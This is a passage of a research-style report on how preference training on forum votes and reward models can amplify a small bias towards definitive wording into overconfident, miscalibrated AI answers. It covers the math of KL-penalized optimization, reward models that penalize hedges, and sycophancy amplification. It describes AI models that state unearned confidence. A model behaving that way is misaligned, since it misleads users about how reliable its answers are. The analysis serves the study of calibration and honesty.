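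Larger models and longer training both tended to weaken the link between style and the model's choices. This could explain part of the poor performance on subjective tests, because the chatbot users and GPT-4 often favoured longer, more heavily formatted answers. When the researchers adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion one. More training data still brought no improvement, and the researchers did not determine why.

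The study did not measure hedges or strengtheners, so it does not show whether scale will also remove a preference for confident wording. Its results on length suggest a limit to what scale can remove. Human voters somewhat favoured longer answers, and the models' preference for length fell towards the voters' level but stayed above it throughout. More data can teach a model not to exaggerate a habit of the voters, but it won't teach the model to drop a habit they really have, since that would make its predictions worse.

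The researchers also tried to clean the data by removing pairs where an existing reward model's ranking differed from the voters'. This brought only modest gains for Stack Exchange, and they decided against it, arguing that apparent contradictions in the votes reflect genuine human preferences and should not be treated as noise. That is sensible for modeling what people like. But if the aim is to reward correct answers, a pair that ranks "No, it never does" above an answer that correctly notes an exception is an error, even if voters really preferred it.

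Like Askell and colleagues, Wang and colleagues see forum votes mainly as a first stage before training on other human preferences, which could weaken or strengthen whatever the model learned about tone. They also point out that developers can now reward correct mathematics and working code more directly, such as by checking the result automatically. Reward models remain most important for questions without such checks, which are also the questions on which Reddit voters favoured definitive answers.

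## How training turns a small preference into overconfident wording

The usual method of training a language model on votes pushes it towards high scores rather than towards the voters' proportions. If Reddit voters choose the more definitive of two answers 54% of the time, the resulting small bonus for definitive wording can lead the model to use it almost every time.

### Reward minus a penalty

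A reward model is most reliable on text that resembles its training data, so developers subtract a penalty when the policy drifts away from the model it started as. For each question, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second measures drift from the starting model π₀. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. β sets how strongly drift is penalized. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy close to text that the reward model was trained on.

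The best policy has an exact formula. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. At the optimum no such transfer can help, which means that a little extra probability must be worth the same on every answer:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) = \text{constant}$$

Solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

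where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is only one such optimum because, as *EXACT* (2026) notes in its version of the derivation, the objective is strictly concave. Physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

Z cancels when we compare two answers, a and b:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\times e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$$

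Training therefore multiplies the odds of one wording over another by the exponential of the reward gap divided by β. Since β is usually much smaller than 1, dividing by it magnifies the gap.

### From 54% to 96%

A win rate of 54% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.16. Suppose a policy initially gives the same answer in definitive wording half the time and with a hedge the other half, and the reward model's scores for the two versions differ only by that gap.

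| β | Odds of definitive wording multiplied by | Share of definitive wording after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 54% |
| 0.35 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 25 | 96% |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the voters' split, but only because it started at 50%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proves that the standard objective does not generally produce a policy that matches people's preferences.

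Developers have used values near the bottom of the table. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.35 in an early run and 0.05 in their main ones. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues also used 0.05, and lowered it to 0.0325 with their larger reward models. At 0.0325, the share in the example would be 99%.

The penalty does little to stop this because changing the tone adds little to it. Moving from 50% to 96% adds 0.53 to the KL term, which raises the penalty by 0.026 at β = 0.05, while the average reward rises by 0.074. Stiennon and colleagues' final summarizing models had drifted by 14 and 18 on the same scale, so a change of 0.53 would be a small part of the total.

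These percentages describe a policy that fully optimizes the objective, which a real policy may not do. They also depend on the scale of the rewards. Ivison and colleagues used the reward model's outputs unchanged, but doubling every reward would have the same effect as halving β.

Developers also have reasons not to make β too small. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers preferred the summaries after light training, but with much heavier training, the reward model eventually gave higher scores to summaries that labelers liked less. When Ivison and colleagues lowered β with their smaller reward model, overall performance dropped sharply. But on a test judged by GPT-4, whose preferences were used to train the reward model, scores were highest at the lowest β they tried. A developer who relies only on such a test could easily miss a loss of useful hedges, because the judge may share the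 voters' taste.

### Why calibration suffers

The multiplier depends on the reward gap and β, not on whether the model knows the answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It knows the subject of 50 and gets 90% of those right, and it guesses on the other 50 and gets 40% right. Before training, its wording is informative because it is definitive on 80% of the questions it knows and 20% of those it guesses. Training with a reward gap of 0.16 and β = 0.05 then multiplies the odds of definitive wording by about 25 for both groups of questions.

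| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Definitive wording on known questions | 80% | 99% |
| Definitive wording on guesses | 20% | 86% |
| Accuracy of definitive answers | 80% | 67% |
| Wrong answers that carry a hedge | 25 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

The model gets 65 answers right in both cases, so an accuracy test would show no change. But a reader who has learned to expect definitive answers to be right 80% of the time now overestimates their accuracy by 13 percentage points. A reader who double-checks only the hedged answers catches 4 errors instead of 25. Most of the new definitive answers are guesses, because the model was already definitive about most of what it knew.

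Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that how far training shifts a model's behaviour depends on how mixed that behaviour was at the start. The shift is close to zero if the model already behaves one way almost every time. Training that favours confident wording would therefore change little in a model that never hedges, and do the most damage to one that still hedges selectively.

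Token probabilities can become overconfident for a related reason. If voters favour one of two rival answers by 54 to 46, and the starting model is evenly split between them, the same calculation gives the favoured answer a probability of 96%, which is more confidence than the votes alone justify. But if the reward depends only on tone, the model's relative probabilities for "it can" and "it can't" within each tone stay the same. So the wording can become miscalibrated while a measure based on token probabilities barely changes.

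### When votes would teach calibration

So far the reward for definitive wording has been the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Voters who catch errors could change that. Suppose a definitive answer earns +1 if it seems right and −1 if readers catch an error, while a hedged answer earns 0 either way. Let p be the chance that the answer is right and d the share of wrong answers that readers catch. The definitive version then earns, on average,

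$$p + (1-p)\bigl[(1-d) - d\bigr] = 1 - 2d(1-p)$$

This is more than the hedged version earns whenever

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{2d}$$

| Share of errors caught (d) | Definitive wording pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 or less | No threshold: it always pays |

The detection rate of d = 0.61 comes from Kabir and colleagues' study, in which programmers overlooked 39% of the errors. When readers catch errors at that rate, a writer who is only 20% sure of an answer still does slightly better by sounding certain. In the 100-question example, where 40% of guesses are right, a model trained with d = 0.61 and β = 0.05 would state 98% of its guesses definitively. If readers caught every error, it would learn to hedge nearly all of them.

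The thresholds are sensitive to the payoffs, which are invented. If a hedged answer earned half a point whether or not it was right, the threshold at d = 0.61 would rise from 0.18 to 0.59. If a caught error lost only half a point, definitive wording would always have the higher expected score at that detection rate. The second case may be closer to Stack Exchange, where users have needed far more reputation to vote an answer down than up, so some readers who notice an error can't penalize it.

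Even with perfect detection, training would teach only crude calibration. A writer who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure would both do best by stating the claim without hedging, so readers could not tell them apart.

### What a proper scoring rule does differently

A proper scoring rule is a way of marking stated probabilities so that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasting. It is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of being right is p, the average score is

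$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when q = p. Someone who is right 70% of the time scores 0.21 on average by saying "70%", 0.25 by saying "50%" and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Overstating or understating confidence adds a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between q and p. Votes don't work this way, because voters react to the answer as a whole and nothing ties the size of the penalty to how sure the writer sounded.

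But a proper scoring rule works only if answers are marked accurately. Suppose the marks came from readers who miss 39% of errors. They would accept an answer with probability 1 − d(1 − p), where p is the chance that the answer is right and d is the share of errors they catch, here 61%. The model would therefore learn to state 63% confidence in a guess with a 40% chance of being right. Its stated confidence would match how often readers accept its answers, but overstate how often those answers are right.

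### When tone and content come together

The calculation from 54% to 96% assumes that each answer comes in two tones with identical content. Real definitive answers also tend to differ in what they claim, so their rewards vary. Shapira and colleagues worked out this case for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their result applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Training multiplies the odds of definitive wording by the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's definitive answers, divided by the same average over its hedged answers.

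This average weights the highest rewards very heavily when β is small. Suppose every hedged answer scores 0, one definitive answer in ten scores 0.3, and the rest score −0.1. Definitive answers score lower on average (−0.06), and at β = 1 training makes them slightly rarer. At β = 0.05, training multiplies their odds by about 40, because the policy learns to write the one in ten that scores well. Whether this harms calibration depends on why those answers score well. If they are the correct ones, the confident tone is justified.

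The 54% figure can also be an average of two opposite preferences. Suppose voters choose the definitive answer 60% of the time on nine questions in ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, where its error is obvious. They still choose it 54% of the time overall. But a reward model that could distinguish the two kinds of question would score definitive answers slightly lower than hedged ones on average, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many mild wins, as Shapira and colleagues also point out. The policy would learn to hedge on questions where voters can see the mistake and to sound certain on the rest.

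Shapira and colleagues also tested whether reward gaps predict behaviour. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then sampled several replies per question and kept the one with the highest reward, as a simple substitute for training. Taking more samples made agreement more common on the questions where it had the higher average reward, and less common on the others. The experiment supports the general mechanism, but they did not measure confident wording.

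### Reward models that detect errors

A reward model may detect some errors that voters miss, or learn from the voters who noticed them. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of people in summaries, for instance turning the person who was hurt into the one who did the hurting, and their larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. That model could check each summary against the full post, which is much easier than judging an answer about Git from memory.

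A reward model can detect errors and still harm calibration. Suppose it gives 2 points for a correct answer and, separately, 0.16 for definitive wording. Training will make the policy more accurate, so more of its confidence will be deserved. But at β = 0.05, training will also multiply the odds of definitive wording by 25 for any given claim, right or wrong. To teach the policy when to hedge, the reward model has to score a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without one. In the summary experiments, the reward model that detected swapped roles also had a superficial bias towards long summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the edit only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

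Ivison and colleagues' results on Stack Exchange votes leave the question open. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Direct preference optimization on 500,000 pairs raised their model's score from 56.6 to 67.4. With about 61,000 pairs the score was 56.2, and training the policy with a separate reward model on the same pairs gave 54.2. So training on votes did not consistently make the model less truthful. But the score counts only answers that are both truthful and informative, so it would not fall if a model replaced a justified "I don't know" with a confident guess.

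### Whether later training undoes the shift

Developers often train a policy in several stages. If each stage penalizes drift from the model that the previous stage produced, the multipliers combine:

$$\text{final odds} = \text{starting odds}\times e^{g_1/\beta_1 + g_2/\beta_2}$$

where g₁ and g₂ are the reward gaps between definitive and hedged wording in the two stages. A second stage with raters who favour hedged answers by 54 to 46 would exactly cancel the first at the same β. A stage that is neutral about tone would leave the shift in place. And if both stages have the same small preference for definitive answers, two rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one at 0.05. Correcting the tone may therefore take only a mild preference in the other direction, but it has to come from somewhere. A uniform preference for hedges would also restore the old wording without making the model any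 better at deciding when to use it.

### The "polite liar" argument

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, makes the stronger claim that training on human preferences makes a model indifferent to truth. DeVilling borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care about it. In this account, raters reward fluent, helpful, complete answers and mark down admissions of doubt, so the model learns to sound knowledgeable whether or not it has grounds for what it says.

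The paper is conceptual and presents no new data. Its most useful contribution is the example of a model whose internal confidence is perfectly calibrated but which phrases every reply as "The answer is X", so readers can't tell when its confidence is low. The calculation that considers only tone shows how training could produce such a model.

DeVilling goes too far in saying that under this reward "truth carries no gradient", meaning that being right earns nothing extra. Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained on forum votes got better at rejecting planted errors, and the models that Stiennon and colleagues trained could detect swapped roles. Overconfidence can arise even when the reward favors truth. With the payoffs above, readers who catch half of all errors do reward truth, since a right answer always earns +1 and a wrong one averages 0, but a writer never gains by hedging.

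The argument also depends on which responses raters prefer. DeVilling says that raters often pick a confident but slightly wrong response over a hedged but accurate one, and later that they consistently prefer assertive text to hedged text. The paper cites Stiennon and colleagues for both claims, but their study supports neither, because it didn't compare hedged answers with confident ones. Its labelers compared short summaries of Reddit posts and rated them for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The instructions capped the accuracy rating at 5 out of 7 for any summary that contained something not in the post, and the model trained on the labelers' choices scored higher for accuracy than the models it was compared with.

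The closest example to DeVilling's scenario is about a nervous bride. The first summary says she has doubts about trying on wedding dresses, which she never quite said. The second is accurate but leaves out most of her problem. Four labelers chose the first and three the second. The researchers picked this case from ten on which labelers disagreed, to illustrate a conflict between accuracy and coverage. The accurate summary begins with "I think", but the phrase expresses the bride's worry about bursting into tears, so it isn't evidence of how labelers react to a writer who is unsure of the facts.

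## Measured effects on reward models and on the models they train

No known study has trained a language model on forum votes and measured its calibration before and after. One study measured truthfulness after training on votes, and others measured confidence after training on other kinds of preference data. With those other kinds of data, reward models penalize hedges heavily, and language models state higher confidence after training. But training can also make a model more accurate, so its calibration error does not always rise.

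### Training on Reddit and Stack Exchange votes

Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2, a chat model with 13 billion parameters that had learned from example conversations but not from preferences. They trained copies of it on 14 sets of preference pairs. Two of these sets came from forum votes. One was a Stack Exchange collection, and the other was SHP-2, a Stanford dataset that covers both Reddit and Stack Exchange.

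One of the two algorithms compared was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a separate reward model. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value model, predicts the score. If the answer scores higher than predicted, training makes its tokens more likely, and if it scores lower, less likely. PPO keeps each update small and applies the penalty for drift at every token.

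Direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, starts from the formula for the best policy, π\* = π₀e^(r/β)/Z, and solves it for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The last term cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. Putting the difference into the usual loss for reward models gives a loss for the policy itself:

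$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{preferred}})}{\pi_0(y_{\text{preferred}})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_0(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

Training on this loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model.

PPO and DPO could affect hedging differently. In PPO, the reward model scores answers that the policy has just written, so a reward model that gives "I'm not sure" a low score directly penalizes the policy's own hedges. DPO trains only on the answers in the dataset, which in this case forum users wrote, so it can discourage a hedge only if answers with similar hedges lose comparisons in that dataset.

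The results for forum votes were mixed:

| Training | Pairs | Truthfulness | Factual knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 56.6 | 55.4 | 45.1 |
| DPO on SHP-2 | 500,000 | 62.2 | 55.4 | 40.3 |
| DPO on Stack Exchange | 500,000 | 67.4 | 55.7 | 39.6 |
| DPO on Stack Exchange | 60,908 | 56.2 | 55.3 | 42.4 |
| PPO on Stack Exchange | 60,908 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 46.4 |

The truthfulness score is the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that two language models, trained as graders, classify as both true and informative. The benchmark has about 800 questions, so the drop from 56.6 to 54.2 is about 20 answers.

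That drop was not limited to forum votes, since PPO gave a lower truthfulness score than DPO on four of the five datasets where the researchers compared them. However, votes do seem to have been an inefficient way to improve truthfulness. With the same number of pairs, DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had rated, raised the score to 69.3.

The gains probably came from the model answering differently rather than knowing more, since its score on a broad test of facts hardly changed. Llama 2 Chat, another model in the study, scored slightly lower on that test (53.2) but scored 88.0 for truthfulness.

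These results do not measure calibration, because TruthfulQA does not record how sure an answer sounds. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 replies of "I don't know". Those 20 replies are true but uninformative, so the model scores 60. If it learns to guess confidently on those questions and gets five right, its score rises to 65, even though it now gives 15 more wrong answers, all stated confidently. A higher score can therefore come with better or worse calibration.

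### What else the votes in SHP-2 reward

Tone is one of many things a model could learn from votes. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examines which features of an answer predict preference in SHP-2, using answers from a single Reddit community, AskAcademia. Each feature's score is the number of pairs in which the preferred answer had more of it, minus the number in which it had less, divided by the total. A score of 0.2 means that the answer with more of the feature won 60% of the time.

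Addressing the question had the highest score (0.248, or a 62% win rate), followed by the share of extra helpful facts (0.193), the number of facts (0.162) and length (0.151). Coherence and fluency scored lower. The study did not measure hedging or confidence. Movva and colleagues found a win rate of about 54% for definitive answers, which converts to a score of 0.08, close to the one for fluency (0.088).

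Answers with a larger share of potentially misleading statements won slightly more often (0.089), but this is poor evidence that voters reward falsehood. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its instructions counted medical, legal and financial advice as potentially misleading. When the researchers checked its work, most of the errors they found were false positives.

Oh and colleagues also asked language models to write five answers to each post that would deserve scores from 1 to 5. GPT-4o made the better answer longer 96.4% of the time, and a version of Tülu trained with PPO did so 82.2% of the time, although voters chose the longer answer only about 58% of the time. The researchers did not test these models before preference training, so something other than that training may have caused the exaggeration.

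In a separate comparison on summarizing Reddit posts, reward models' rankings of the features were closer to people's rankings than those of the language models trained with them. This is consistent with training exaggerating a mild preference into a strong tendency, but the researchers did not test whether the same happens with confidence.

### How reward models score a hedge

Zhou and colleagues measured how tone affects the scores given by a public reward model from OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot. They gave the model questions about capital cities, paired with the openings of answers, such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

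Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain statements and hedges implies that people would prefer the plain version 99.7% of the time. Even a hundredth of that gap would be enough for training at β = 0.05 to triple the odds of a plain statement.

The people who labelled the training data had much milder preferences. Zhou and colleagues searched the datasets behind the reward model for hedges and strengtheners, and found hedges in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners, which suggests that they disliked expressions of doubt but did not want extra expressions of certainty.

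The reward model's penalty may have been so much larger for several reasons. The openings stopped before naming a city, so they were unlike the complete answers in its training data. The annotators read whole texts, where a single "perhaps" may have affected a minor point, so they may dislike answers that open with a hedge more than the average suggests. Hedged texts may also have had other faults that the reward model learned to associate with hedging.

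The preferences came from hired annotators and a synthetic dataset, not from forum votes. Two of the datasets used material from Reddit (summaries of posts in one, answers to users' questions in the other), but annotators made the comparisons. Their preference was about as strong as Reddit voters' preference for definitive answers, so a reward model trained on votes might learn a similar penalty. Nobody has checked this, even for WorldPM, the largest reward model trained on forum votes.

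In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unfinished answers by having reward models score complete ones. They tested the OpenAssistant reward model and four newer models that were at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. Each model scored two versions of answers to questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. One version began "The answer is" and the other began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

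A reward model that can tell right answers from wrong ones should rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one and finally an unhedged wrong one. All five reward models preferred the unhedged wrong answer to the hedged wrong one more often than not. Hedging the right answer also reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. With these reward models, a policy that is uncertain of the answer would usually get a higher reward by leaving out the hedge.

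The hedged version is seven words longer, and some of the newer reward models penalize long answers, so length could explain part of the result. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the OpenAssistant model favoured longer answers in a separate test but still preferred the shorter, unhedged version here.

The reward models varied more in how they treated explicit labels. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers and recorded which label earned the most reward. They checked whether a reward model favoured higher confidence on the questions where it could identify the right answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and practically zero for the OpenAssistant one. Some newer reward models therefore link confidence to correctness, but only weakly.

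### What changes in the trained model

If reward models penalize hedges, language models should hedge less after training with them. Zhou and colleagues compared three related GPT-3 models: a base model, one fine-tuned on examples and one trained with human preferences. When asked to express their certainty while answering multiple-choice questions, the first two used more hedges than strengtheners, while the third used more strengtheners. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way, but the chat models had received both kinds of training, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

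Nine chat models, all from 2023 or earlier, answered questions under 49 prompts that asked them to express certainty. Strengtheners appeared in 20% of answers and hedges in 14%. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, so the wording gave some information about accuracy, but almost half of the confident answers were wrong. When the researchers asked only the question, about 95% of answers contained neither hedges nor strengtheners.

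The readers whom Zhou and colleagues tested relied on plain, unhedged statements about as often as on statements with strengtheners such as "definitely". A reward model that scores plain statements above hedged ones can therefore make a policy seem certain, even if it doesn't train the policy to use strengtheners.

In their fifty-round game, overconfidence also seemed to do lasting harm. Participants who had seen strengtheners on five wrong answers in the first twenty rounds averaged only 86% in the remaining rounds, when the wording was reliable again. Those who had seen needless hedges recovered to 98%. The first group also relied more often on hedged answers, all of which were wrong, so the misplaced confidence had made hedges less useful too.

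### Stated confidence before and after preference training

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied numerical confidence scores instead of hedges. They took pairs of preferred and rejected answers from RewardBench, a test of reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8". They gave one copy of each answer a random low score from 0 to 3 and an identical copy a high one from 7 to 10.

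ArmoRM, the reward model the researchers examined most closely, usually gave the high-confidence copy of an answer more reward, even when people had rejected that answer. A model trained with DPO, which has its own implicit reward, did the same. When they gave preferred answers low confidence and rejected ones high confidence, both models chose the rejected answer much more often than before.

The researchers then asked language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The models gave a range of scores before preference training, but their scores clustered near the top of the scale after training with PPO or DPO.

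To measure calibration, they trained Llama 3 8B with PPO in two ways. The first used ordinary prompts, while the second added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so the uncorrected reward model also scored the stated confidence. The table shows ECE when the model answered without explaining its reasoning. The figure in brackets is accuracy plus ECE, an estimate of the model's average stated confidence. The estimate is exact if the model is overconfident at every confidence level and too high otherwise.

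| Question set | Before PPO | After ordinary PPO | After PPO with confidence requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 (93%) | 0.173 (94%) | 0.222 (100%) |
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 (97%) | 0.068 (98%) | 0.096 (100%) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 (87%) | 0.425 (89%) | 0.548 (99%) |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 (91%) | 0.408 (91%) | 0.495 (100%) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.861 (98%) | 0.884 (99%) | 0.895 (100%) |
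| Object counting | 0.505 (99%) | 0.508 (100%) | 0.497 (100%) |

After ordinary PPO, this model's ECE fell on four of the six question sets, and on five when the model reasoned step by step, although Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration. The results for a second model, Mistral 7B, fit their description better. Its ECE rose on five of the six sets with direct answers, though never by more than 0.02, and the changes were mixed with step-by-step reasoning.

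ECE can fall while a model becomes more confident if its accuracy rises faster. When Llama reasoned step by step on GSM8K, PPO raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and its estimated average confidence from 98.5% to 99.6%, while its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. Estimated confidence rose after ordinary PPO in all 12 Llama comparisons and in all six direct-answer comparisons for Mistral.

ECE fell, but stated confidence did not consistently become a better guide to which answers were right. Across the 12 Llama comparisons, AUROC rose in six and fell in six. It stayed below 0.7 throughout and was often close to 0.5, so a reader using the stated scores to pick out errors would often have done little better than chance.

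PPO with confidence requests tests the mechanism more directly than ordinary PPO, which included no request for a numerical confidence rating. When the reward model could score that rating, Llama learned to state nearly full confidence in almost everything. After training, its ECE was higher on five of the six direct-answer sets, even though its accuracy had improved on four of those five. The effect on Mistral was smaller.

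This is good evidence that a biased reward model can make a language model overconfident, at least in its numerical confidence scores. But Leng and colleagues used mixtures of public preference data and did not isolate any data that came from forum votes. Most preference data also contain no lines like "Confidence: 8", so how a reward model scores such a line may depend on how it generalizes from other text. They also tested two corrections, one to the reward model and one to the way PPO calculates rewards.

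### Token probabilities and the GPT-4 report

Earlier evidence concerned token probabilities. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included two calibration curves, which plot the probability a model assigns to its answers against how often they are right. GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before the later stages of training, but much less closely afterwards. Leng and colleagues cite the report as evidence of overconfidence and suggest that preference training may concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer answers.

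That explanation agrees with the calculation in which a 54% preference between two answers becomes a 96% probability. But the curves compare a model before and after its developer's whole training process, so they can't show how much of the change came from preferences, let alone from a preference for confident wording. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-4 many times since.

### Calibration in current models

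The confidence scores of the best recent models are much better calibrated than those of the small models that Leng and colleagues trained. *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) reports an ECE of 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer versions usually did better than older ones from the same company. ECE fell from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.096 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, had an ECE of 0.344. A human tester was better calibrated than any of the models.

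*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found a similar spread when models labelled texts and stated their confidence in each label. Three Claude models had median expected calibration errors between 0.066 and 0.075, while the other 16 language models were all above 0.157.

A model that is well calibrated on one task may be less so on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had the lowest ECEs, at 0.12. Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model but had an ECE of 0.27. When GPT-5.2 chose the highest of five confidence levels, the gap between its confidence and accuracy was only 0.008, so its calibration error came mostly from the lower levels.

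GPT-5.6 Sol did worse at the top of the confidence scale in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a study of models that answer questions as agents. The model gave almost all of its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. In the simpler of two conditions, 123 answers fell in that range, with an average stated confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. The scores overstated its accuracy by about 16 points and were of little use for finding the 21 wrong answers. Claude Fable 5's confidence scores were more widely spread.

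These results show that a model's stated confidence can still be fairly well calibrated after a modern training process. But they don't rule out harm from preference training, because developers may add other training that improves calibration, and the studies did not test the same models at earlier stages.

The researchers also had to ask for the numbers. In ordinary answers, users see only the wording, and the evidence on wording is less encouraging. Sadi and colleagues found that five open-weight models left about three quarters of their wrong answers unhedged. They also tested whether the models hedged more when a question's meaning had to be guessed, for example by shortening a question about Geronimo's tribe to "Of which tribe was this chief?"

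When given the shortened questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. But they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to the shortened questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the full ones, a difference that could be chance. They began only 5.7% of their answers to the shortened questions by stating an assumption or mentioning the missing detail.

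Only 2.1% of the wrong answers contained strengtheners such as "definitely", while 73.2% were plain statements or had mild qualifications such as "generally". The OpenAssistant reward model would encourage a similar pattern, with mostly plain statements and few strengtheners or hedges. This doesn't show that a reward model caused the pattern, since the instruction to answer concisely would also favour plain statements.

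The hedging percentages also warrant some caution because they depend on how the two raters settled borderline cases. The raters at first agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.498). After rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again, they agreed perfectly.

Even when models hedge, their choice of phrase may be a poor guide to their confidence. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions and ranked each model's phrases by how confident the model was when it used them. The rankings were fairly consistent across question sets, with a correlation of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged answers. When the researchers removed the unhedged answers, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27.

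For these two models, whether an answer contains a hedge is more informative than whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly". Training that removes hedges would remove the more reliable signal. The small Qwen3-1.7B doesn't fit this pattern, because leaving out the unhedged answers made almost no difference.

### What each study tested

The studies differ in where their preference data came from, which kind of confidence they measured, and which step from votes to calibration they tested. Only the first two studies in the table isolated forum votes, and neither measured confidence.

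| Study | Source of preferences | Confidence or calibration measured | Step tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | Reddit and Stack Exchange votes, separately from other data | None; truthfulness only | From votes to the trained model |
| Oh and colleagues | Votes in one Reddit community | None; other features of answers | What voters favour |
| Zhou and colleagues | Annotators and synthetic data for the reward model; developers' own data for the GPT and Llama models | Hedges and strengtheners in prose | From preferences to reward scores; wording before and after training |
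| Fein and colleagues | Various preference datasets | Rewards for hedges and confidence labels | Reward scores |
| Leng and colleagues | Mixed public preference data | Stated numbers (ECE and AUROC) | Reward scores; calibration before and after training |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 report | OpenAI's own training data | Token probabilities | Calibration before and after later training |
| Sadi and colleagues | Developers' own data | Unprompted hedges in prose | Finished models only |
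| Liu and Cohan | Developers' own data | Match between hedges and the model's own confidence | Finished models only |
| *ConfidenceBench* | Developers' own data | Stated numbers (ECE) | Finished models only |
| *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* | Developers' own data | Stated numbers (ECE) | Finished models only |
| *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* | Developers' own data | Stated confidence levels (ECE) | Finished models only |
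| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | Developers' own data | Stated numbers, compared with accuracy | Finished models only |

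## Ways to stop votes from rewarding unearned confidence

The remedies with the best measured results bypass votes. They reward a model for stating confidence levels that match how often it is right, which requires questions with known answers. Changes to the forum or the preference data could cover more kinds of questions, but no known study shows that they improve calibration.

### Separate votes for quality and agreement

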